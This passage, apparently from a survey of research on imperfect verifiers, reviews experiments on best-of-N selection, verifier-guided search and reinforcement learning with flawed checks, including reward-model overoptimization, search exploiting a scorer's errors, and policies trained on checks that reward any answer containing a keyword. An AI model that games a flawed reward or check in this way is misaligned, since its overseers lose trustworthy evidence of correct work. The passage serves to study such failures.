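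Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, and illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers are always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Selection then favours answers much longer than any in that data, even though the extra length has stopped improving them.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measures how far the proxy departs from another neural network, whose scores may differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and the resulting error could go in either direction. Reward models tend to agree with one another, so the proxy and the gold model may both overrate some outputs, which the experiment would count as successes. But the gold model also has to score increasingly unusual text, and could underrate outputs that people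 would like.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its stand-in for the truth was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs, so the same question applies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that researchers have often taken the proxy as given, without asking how much optimisation its training data can support.

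### Short test suites as the verifier, long ones as the truth

Programming tasks offer a better stand-in for the truth, because anyone can run a program on more inputs. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much longer extended suites as the truth. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from most models. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program returned them rounded down to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

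Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, and several models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. On tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, a model's ability was more strongly related to its reliability than across all tasks.

The team then added a penalty for wrong programs. A system resamples until a program passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. It scores 1 for a correct program and 0 if no program passes, and it loses points if a wrong program passes. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the score did not count computing power. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make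 no attempts.

The best limit on attempts was not always so low. As Llama-3.1-70B made more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply. This share rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so they could usefully make many more attempts when penalties were small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The extended tests can also be wrong, and in 28 MBPP tasks they rejected every program that had passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it. The team traced most of these cases to a fault in the extended tests' code and excluded the tasks. The verifier was also better than many that would be used in practice, because its tests were written by people and the team assumed it accepted every correct program. Tests written by a model could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

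### Flipping a perfect grader's verdicts

Experimenters cannot easily vary the errors a test suite makes. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, instead started with an accurate grader and added errors in known amounts. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics questions. The grader compared each answer with the reference, and Hou then reversed some of its verdicts at random. Every version of the verifier chose from the same 16,384 answers.

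| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| Best of 32, exact verdicts | 77.2% |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Best of 32, 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Best of 32, 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Best of 32, checking only the format | 21.3% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |

When every verdict was correct, selection found a correct answer whenever the 32 attempts included one. Flipping 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of the gain, and with 30% flipped, selection did worse than taking the most common answer. The format check accurately identified well-formed answers, but these were hardly more likely to be correct than the model's other answers.

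The low precision of the accepted answers explains the large losses better than Hou's explanation does. Hou argues that the best candidates' scores are so close that a small error can change the winner, but these verdicts only accept or reject, so the accepted answers are tied. When 10% of its verdicts are flipped, the verifier has the same error rates as the one in the confusion table, whose precision was 69%. That figure is too high here, because none of the 32 answers was correct on 23% of the questions, so every acceptance there was a mistake. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 59%, and differences in difficulty among the remaining questions could account for the rest of the gap.

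Hou also trained the model on the same faulty verdicts. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact verdicts gave, while selection kept only 57% of its gain. Random flips reduce the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still earn more, and training averages over thousands of verdicts. Selection has only 32 verdicts from which to choose an answer to each question. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, and training on the format check achieved only 30% and 16% of the improvement from exact verdicts.

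### A learned scorer against execution

A learned scorer's errors depend on what is in the output, unlike random flips. Reddy M and Karmakar compared such a scorer with execution on small synthetic programs. The hidden program in each task has four operations, chosen from six simple ones such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate's true score is the share of eight input-output pairs that it reproduces when run. The learned scorer is a linear model that scores a program without running it, using the program's length and counts of its operations and pairs of neighbouring operations. For each task, it learned from 1,000 random programs with known scores.

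With one candidate, the average true score over 60 tasks was 0.079. When execution chose the best of 2,048 candidates, the average rose to 0.83. The proxy scores of the learned scorer's picks kept rising as candidates were added, but their true score peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. That was still slightly better than picking a candidate at random, but it was almost none of the improvement that execution gave.

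Reddy M and Karmakar then wrote down their predictions and repeated the experiment with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks. The simple scorer's curve levelled off, with a true score of 0.191 at 256 candidates and 0.184 at 4,096, a difference well within chance. They had predicted another collapse. A stronger scorer, built from decision trees with 359 features, kept improving, from 0.056 with one candidate to 0.357 with 4,096, but its picks achieved a shrinking share of the score that selection by execution achieved on the same candidates, down to 59%.

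They also found a mistake in one of their planned tests, which compared each task's final score with its highest score along the curve to detect a decline. The highest of 13 noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance, so this test can show a decline even in a curve that rises steadily. The same problem can affect any peak read off a noisy best-of-N curve.

For a more realistic test, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs for MBPP and HumanEval, and had two language-model judges score the programs without running them. The true score came from the programs' own tests. On MBPP, the weaker judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 84% of the best possible true score when choosing between two programs and 73% when choosing among 32. On HumanEval, its share fell from 89% to 75%. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell only from 86% to 82% on MBPP, which could be chance. The best available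 program also improves as the number of candidates grows, so a falling share does not mean that the chosen programs got worse.

The losses were much larger in another test, which used scorers trained on human-written programs for other problems. The simpler scorer's share fell from 33% with four candidates to under 2% with 256, and a stronger scorer also reached only about 5%. A scorer that relies only on the surface features of code may be a poor guide to whether a program solves the problem.

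The judges made mistakes even when the generator was not trying to deceive them. Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 ordinary attempts at each problem and used the test results to find the program that the weaker judge overrated most. On average, the judge's score for this program was 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, at least one program got 0.8 or more from the judge but 0.2 or less from the tests. When a model was instead told to write subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was correct, and the judge underrated it. The 0.53 average covers only the most overrated program for each problem, whereas best-of-32 selection picks the program with the highest judge score, which is often correct.

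### Why an answer that took many attempts deserves less trust

When a system resamples until the verifier accepts, the number of attempts is evidence about the answer. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses to each mathematics problem and checked them with an answer matcher. They grouped the problems by how many responses it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected. Three mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

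They judged 28% of accepted responses wrong when the problem needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. With 100 responses per group, the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last is too large for that. Two language-model judges marked fewer responses wrong, but their rates also rose, from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other.

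These rates are very high for an answer matcher, probably because a correct final answer could still count as wrong. The language-model judges were instructed to fail a correct answer if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and the human reviewers seem to have applied a similar standard. Many of the false positives may therefore be correct answers reached by luck.

The trend comes from the mix of easy and hard problems, as in the earlier calculation, where most late acceptances were wrong answers to hard problems. On any given problem, the generator is no more likely to be wrong on its eighth attempt than on its first.

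A two-type model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval gives a sense of the numbers. In this model, 58% of the tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. They therefore reject the first attempt on about 10% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is easy after one rejection is

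0.58 × 0.0975 / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 17%.

Repeating the calculation for later attempts gives the following table.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 62% |

With one attempt, the system returns a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. If it keeps trying until a program passes, these figures rise to 72% and 28%, so the extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it should make none.

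Rao and colleagues derive the same trend with a continuous range of difficulty. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones, and that all probabilities of success are equally likely before any attempt. They find that the chance that the first accepted answer is wrong rises with every additional attempt and approaches 100% in the limit. In the two-type model it never exceeds 63%, because the generator sometimes solves even the hard tasks. The limit therefore depends on how many problems the generator almost never solves.

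Drawing more attempts also makes it more likely that a response will match a wrong answer key. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answers to 20% of their problems with "0" and looked for responses that matched a false reference. They found matches for 4.3% of the samples with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with 16. A developer who resamples to collect training data for hard problems will therefore also collect more responses that match a faulty key.

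### Why some curves fall, some flatten and some keep rising

The curves differ mainly because the verifiers differ in how often their highly ranked outputs are correct, as the earlier calculations predict. The highest-scoring of N samples typically falls in about the top 1/N of the scores the verifier gives the generator's outputs.

In the small programming experiment, the highest execution score means that a program reproduces all eight outputs, which is what the true score measures, so drawing more candidates can only help. The linear scorer gives its highest scores to programs with the most favourable operation counts. These counts are some guide to quality among ordinary programs, but programs with the most extreme counts may not work. The scorer's curve rose while selection was choosing among ordinary programs and fell when it reached the extreme ones.

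The decision-tree scorer could use many more features, and its higher scores still went to better programs with up to 4,096 candidates. Quality could still fall with more candidates, since selection had reached only about the top 0.02% of the scorer's scores. The linear scorer's plateau in the larger experiment suggests that, beyond 256 candidates, higher scores were no longer related to program quality.

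When a verifier only accepts or rejects, all accepted outputs are tied, and accuracy levels off at the verifier's precision, as calculated earlier. This explains why Stroebl and colleagues had to penalise wrong programs to make their curves turn down. Language-model judges probably fall in between. Reddy M and Karmakar describe their judges' scores as coarse and often at the top of the scale, so many programs would have tied for first place. These ties, along with the judges' greater ability, may help explain why their losses were mild.

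Majority voting stops improving with more samples for another reason. The vote settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Iyengar reports that on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, the accuracy of voting among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98%.

Voting can get worse with more samples if a problem has several correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that is right 60% of the time, with its correct answers split equally among four versions and its wrong answers all the same. Each correct version gets 15% of the votes and the wrong answer gets 40%, so with enough samples voting is almost always wrong.

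The verifier built by Vaidya and colleagues uses fixed rules to test whether an answer about cause and effect is valid for a given causal diagram. On one set of such questions, it chose a valid answer from eight samples 42% of the time, while voting, a reward model and a language-model judge all stayed near 30%. Its lead grew as the number of samples rose to 32. Here the verifier applied the same test as the final grading, so it was unlikely to give a wrong answer its highest score. In other tests, the verifier had to rely on a diagram that the model had drawn from a text, but Vaidya and colleagues graded the answers against the original diagram. A mistake in the model's diagram could therefore give a wrong answer a perfect score.

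As noted earlier, experiments with few candidates can miss a later decline. Cobbe and colleagues would have seen only improvement if they had stopped at 100 solutions. The tests of Claude judges stopped at 32 programs, so they don't rule out a decline with a few hundred.

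## Search guided step by step by a learned scorer

In best-of-N selection, the generator finishes every solution before the verifier scores any of them. In guided search, a learned scorer ranks the partial solutions after each step of reasoning, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores and drops the rest. The generator therefore doesn't continue attempts that already look bad. But the search never returns to what it has dropped, so if the scorer underrates every promising partial solution at one step, accurate scores at later steps cannot recover them.

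### Beam search with a process verifier

The most common form of guided search is beam search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version with two settings, the number of candidates K and the number of survivors b:

1. The generator writes K candidates for the first step.
2. The scorer rates each partial solution.
3. The search keeps the b partial solutions with the highest scores.
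4. The generator writes K/b different next steps for each of these, which gives K candidates again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all b solutions are complete.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with pruning after each, and a correct path that has survived so far has a 95% chance of surviving the next pruning. Its chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 99.5% at each step.

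Guided search can still be worthwhile because the generator also makes mistakes. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the solution. A single attempt then succeeds 11% of the time. Now suppose guided search draws four candidates per step and keeps one, and the scorer picks a correct candidate 95% of the time when there is one. At least one candidate is correct at 99.8% of the steps, so guided search succeeds about 59% of the time. Four independent attempts generate about as much text but include a correct solution only 37% of the time. Thirty-two attempts include one 97% of the time, while guided search stays below 60% however many candidates it draws, unless the scorer's choices also improve.

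This comparison favours independent attempts in one respect, because it uses coverage, which counts a success if any of the 32 attempts is correct. A user who needs a single answer must still find the correct one among them.

Pruning is safe if the test on partial solutions never rejects one that could still succeed. For example, if a sentence must not contain the letter "e", a program can discard any draft that already contains one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that learned scorers generally lack this guarantee.

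### Repeated sampling catches up

Yu and colleagues measured coverage with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They tried two kinds of scorer. One was an outcome value model, which learns from the final answers of finished solutions to estimate the probability that a partial solution will end correctly. The other was a process verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset whose steps are labelled automatically.

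On GSM8K, search guided by the process verifier beat plain sampling by more than 20 points with one finished solution. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at four solutions. At 32, it led that search by about 20 points and search guided by the process verifier by nearly 30.

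These comparisons give both methods the same number of finished solutions but not the same amount of computation. Guided search drew eight candidate steps for each path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling. Some of its early lead therefore comes from the extra text, and its later deficit would be larger if both methods used equal computation.

The table gives the percentage-point difference in coverage between guided search and plain sampling with DeepSeekMath. In the last two rows, the training data for the generator and scorer excluded problems of the level tested.

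| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
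| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty when the outcome value model guides the search, but is largest at levels 3 and 4 with the process verifier. Yu and colleagues suspect that the process verifier did worse than the outcome value model because of noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd.

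To find out where searches failed, the researchers had the generator complete each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the generator had written valid partial solutions at some step but the scorer had discarded them all. In the other failures, the generator had written none. The scorer failed most often when few of the candidate partial solutions were valid, which is when guided search is supposed to help most. When the generator wrote more candidates for the first step, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the number of problems on which the scorer kept a valid one barely rose and sometimes fell.

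Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the scorer. The first chooses which candidates to keep at random, favouring those with higher scores. This raised how often pruning kept a valid path by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 11.8 points on the levels left out of training. On MATH the most random setting worked best, even though it made a candidate scoring 1 only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. Random draws may help because they are more varied than the highest-scoring candidates, which may often share the same mistake.

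The second method completes each partial solution once and uses the scorer's rating of the finished result. It gained at most 6 points. For both methods, Yu and colleagues measured single prunings, so the improvements don't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

### When the scorer also has to choose the answer

Coverage is the right measure if a proof checker or a reliable test suite will examine every finished solution. Otherwise, the learned scorer also has to choose among the finished solutions, and plain sampling loses part of its advantage.

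*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared the final answers selected by beam search and best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model and a process verifier trained on automatic step labels. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Beam search did much better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-N.

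The results depended strongly on problem difficulty, which the team measured by the generator's success rate. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The team took these as signs that the search was exploiting the scorer's errors.

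Yu and colleagues found the largest deficits on harder problems, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies measure different things. On a hard problem, a single correct solution among 32 attempts counts fully towards coverage, whereas best-of-N benefits only if the scorer scores it highly enough to be selected. On easy problems, both studies found that guided search did worse relative to independent attempts as the budget grew.

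The 2024 team also tried lookahead, in which the generator continues each candidate for up to three more steps before the scorer rates it. With the same amount of compute, lookahead generally did worse than the other methods, even though it should make the scores more accurate. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem that the team used to estimate difficulty.

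*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found much the same with a stronger scorer. It paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process verifier from the same model family and tested the pair on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions by their final scores gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% at best, a difference that could be due to chance, and generated considerably more text. At least one of eight unguided attempts was correct on 79.8% of the problems, so the scorer also missed many correct solutions when choosing among finished ones.

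Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to poor scores for early steps. The correlation between a partial solution's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because early in a solution the generator can still reach a right or wrong answer, so even a perfect estimate of its chances would correlate less with the outcome. But guided search has to start pruning based on these early scores, while best-of-N can wait for the final score.

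### How small errors compound, and why backtracking helps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. Let V(s) be the probability that the generator will complete a partial solution s correctly, and V̂(s) the scorer's estimate of it. If the estimates were exact and the search could examine every possible next step, always taking the step with the highest V would lead to a correct solution whenever one exists, because V(s) is an average of the values of the next steps, so at least one of them has a value at least as high as V(s).

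Rohatgi and colleagues mostly study sampling, which also preserves the variety of correct solutions. The standard method draws the next step a with probability proportional to π(a|s)V̂(s,a), where π(a|s) is the generator's probability of writing a after s. If the estimates V̂ are exact, this method produces correct solutions in the same relative proportions as the generator does.

Small errors in the scorer can distort those proportions. In one of their examples, the generator writes a random string of the letters a, b and c, and the string is correct if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the method writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The resulting distribution overlaps with the right one by about 81% after 100 letters, but by less than 2% after 10,000. Every string is still correct, so the error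 only changes how often each correct string appears.

In a second example, the scorer is never wrong by more than a factor of two but gives no useful guidance. Each step is a 0 or a 1, and the ideal sampler writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer's estimates lag one step behind, so they are the same whether the newest step is a 0 or a 1. The method therefore writes each half the time, as the unguided generator does. But the estimates show whether the previous step was good, which would help if the sampler could go back.

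Their algorithm, VGB, can also delete steps. From a partial solution s, it either adds a next step a with weight π(a|s)V̂(s,a) or deletes the latest step with weight V̂(s). (It also stays put half of the time, for technical reasons.) In the second example, when VGB moves, it deletes the latest step about 41% of the time if that step is a 1 and about 65% of the time if it is a 0, so the bad steps gradually disappear.

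Errors in the scores of partial solutions also largely cancel. If the scorer overrates a partial solution, VGB is more likely to move to it but also more likely to step back from it. In the long run, VGB reaches each finished solution in proportion to the generator's probability of writing it multiplied by that solution's own score.

The strongest guarantee assumes that finished solutions are checked exactly and that the score of every partial solution is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. For solutions of H steps, VGB then comes as close as desired to the ideal distribution in about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may stop at an unfinished solution and have to be restarted, which raises the total to about H³ moves. Drawing whole solutions until one passes the check can take time exponential in H.

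The second assumption is demanding. If a scorer gives some valid partial solution only a hundredth of its true value, the factor (1 + ε)⁴ is 100 million, and a score of zero violates the assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs neither an exact final check nor a limit on every error. It assumes that V̂/V and V/V̂ are both small on average over the ideal sampler's partial solutions. VGB then gives most correct solutions a reasonable chance of appearing, though not in the right proportions. Ordinary training reduces the average error on the generator's own outputs, but a low average there is not enough for this kind of guarantee.

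The experiments with VGB were small. The tasks included bracket sequences of 32 symbols, short Python test cases and 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and the language models had at most about half a billion parameters. VGB mostly gave more faithful or more coherent outputs than the standard method, but usually took more computation. The experiments did not include mathematical reasoning.

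### Newer scorers and gentler pruning

Particle filtering is a compromise between beam search and backtracking. It keeps N partial solutions and, after each step, resamples them with probabilities that depend on how much that step raised their scores, so good ones may be copied and poor ones may survive. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that N proportional to H² is enough for a fixed accuracy if the scorer's errors are moderate. It also proves that any method that never uses later scores to revise earlier choices needs more partial solutions as H grows, even if all scores are within a constant factor of the truth.

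Golowich and colleagues paired a small Qwen2.5 generator with the same 7-billion-parameter process verifier that Cinquin and colleagues used. Particle filtering with 32 partial solutions did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of 500 MATH problems, with the verifier choosing the final answer in both methods. The theory did not explain the size of the benefit. When the team varied the verifier's confidence on ten problems, scores further from the true values often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, despite also removing some correct ones.

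Whether wider search helps can depend on the scorer. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with each of two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a process verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, keeping four paths instead of one raised the accuracy of three generators by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With the generators' own text probabilities as scores, one generator's accuracy stayed level and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. The baseline was a single unguided attempt, so the results don't show that guided search beats best-of-N. The team tried no more than four paths because of the compute required.

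Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to chance, since with more candidates, some wrong one is more likely to get a high score by luck. If the correct candidate is better than the others by Δ and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, they expect search to become harmful beyond 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates. But at roughly this number, the correct candidate only begins to lose more often than it wins. It is still more likely to win than any single wrong one, so choosing by score remains better than choosing at random. The losses they observed therefore probably need another explanation, such as a scorer that systematically scores certain wrong steps too high.

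*GPRM* (2026) reports a clearer success for guided search. With a 4-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-8 averaged 50.1% on six benchmarks, while taking the best of eight candidates at every step averaged 55.0%. With an older scorer, the two methods averaged 49.6% and 49.4%. The new scorer rates each step using a continuation beyond it, and without this lookahead, guided search averaged 48.6%. Lookahead helped here, but guided search also used about 60% more tokens than best-of-8, which may explain part of its lead.

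Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), search guided by step scores reached 66.4% on MATH-500 with a budget of 64, barely above the 65.8% of best-of-N.
- In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), several scorers gave worse results as the beam search budget grew. A scorer trained to judge how useful a partial solution is for reaching the answer did best at every budget, up to 100 candidates.
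- *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter mathematics scorer on data-analysis tasks. Accuracy went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4% as the beam search budget grew. Best-of-N also fell, from 31.3% with 8 samples to 29.1% with 16, so pruning alone cannot explain the problem.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language-model judge to guide beam search on open-ended questions by rating partial responses against a rubric. Larger search budgets improved results in every setting, but on science questions with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, beam search did worse than asking for one response, particularly at smaller budgets.

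## Training experiments in which the checker's errors are known

In the search experiments the generator stayed fixed. In training, each batch of verdicts changes the policy, so a check's errors can alter the outputs it later evaluates. Several teams have studied this by rewarding a policy with a flawed check and grading the same outputs with a trusted check, whose verdicts the policy usually doesn't receive. In most of these studies the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they know exactly what the flawed check gets wrong.

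### How random errors should affect learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for training on a single prompt. Let p now be the probability that the policy answers wrongly (earlier it was the probability of a correct answer). The check has true positive rate t, false positive rate f and Youden's index J = t − f, and its errors are random. Then

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

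where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the check accepts a share s of all answers, σ = √(s(1 − s)).

With the training weights described earlier, correct answers get an average weight of (t − s)/σ and wrong ones get (f − s)/σ, a difference of J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because the policy learns only from prompts on which it produces both kinds of answer, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when the network's internal preference shifts.

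The verifier in the confusion table has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. On a prompt that the policy gets wrong 80% of the time, it accepts 26% of the answers, so σ is 0.44 and p falls at a rate of 0.047η. With a perfect check, σ is 0.40 and the rate is 0.064η, so the errors slow learning to 73% of that rate.

If J is positive, p falls towards zero however small J is. If J is zero, the verdicts do not push p either way. If J is negative, as with a check that accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome as long as J is positive. The exception is a prompt the policy never solves, because it has no correct answer to reinforce.

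They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect check. This estimate holds when about half of the answers are wrong and the two error rates are equal, but their equation implies a greater slowdown later in training. With the verifier above (J = 0.8), reducing wrong answers from 80% to 50% takes 1.3 times as many steps as with a perfect check, and reducing them to 1% takes 2.2 times as many. When nearly every answer is correct, a perfect check gives nearly constant rewards, so a rare wrong answer stands out, but it is harder to distinguish when the verifier also rejects correct answers at random.

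To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks for two passes through the data, with random errors added to the verdicts. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy at J = 0.3 was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for exact verdicts. Because training ran for a fixed number of steps, slower learning led to a lower final score.

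The equation may also explain why false positives do more harm here. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong. A check whose only error is to reject 70% of correct answers has σ = 0.24, while one whose only error is to accept 70% of wrong answers has σ = 0.43. Both have J = 0.3, but the policy learns 1.8 times as fast from the first. On problems the policy gets right 80% of the time, it learns faster from the second.

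More training steps may not close the gap if developers add a penalty on KL divergence. Gupta and Joshi point out that training then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

### How much random error real training tolerates

The studies that report the most tolerance of checker errors reversed verdicts at random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with exact rewards. When half of the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing, as the equation predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts slower learning.

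In the survey's account of *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), reversing the verdicts on up to 15% of whole groups of responses lowered the best validation reward by less than two points. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, cite the same study for an even smaller loss, within one point at 20%. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts caused a larger loss, between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

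A likely reason is that reversing the check's verdicts on a whole group has no effect when all its answers are equally good. If the check rejects all eight answers in a group where every answer is correct, their rewards are still equal and the policy learns nothing from them. But if it rejects only one, that answer gets a weight of about −2.6, and training makes it less likely.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but they studied a different error. They replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Gupta and Joshi report losses that grew steadily with the share of replaced answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. A faulty key of this kind rejects the right answer every time the question comes up and accepts a mistake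 the model tends to make, so more training cannot average the error out. J is negative on that question, even if its average over all questions is high.

Surprisingly, an answer key meant to be completely wrong lowered the score by only 9.8 points. About 16% of its references were in fact correct, but that can explain only part of the result. Another experiment in the survey offers a possible reason. Random rewards, with J = 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A good MATH-500 score from a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that training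 works despite a bad check. Lv's result is more convincing than most, because learning stopped when J reached zero.

Training settings also affect how much harm a checker's errors do. In a third study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its training runs omitted clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

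### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave the check systematic errors instead. Their problems are sums that a program can compute exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with each flawed check and measured accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
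|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

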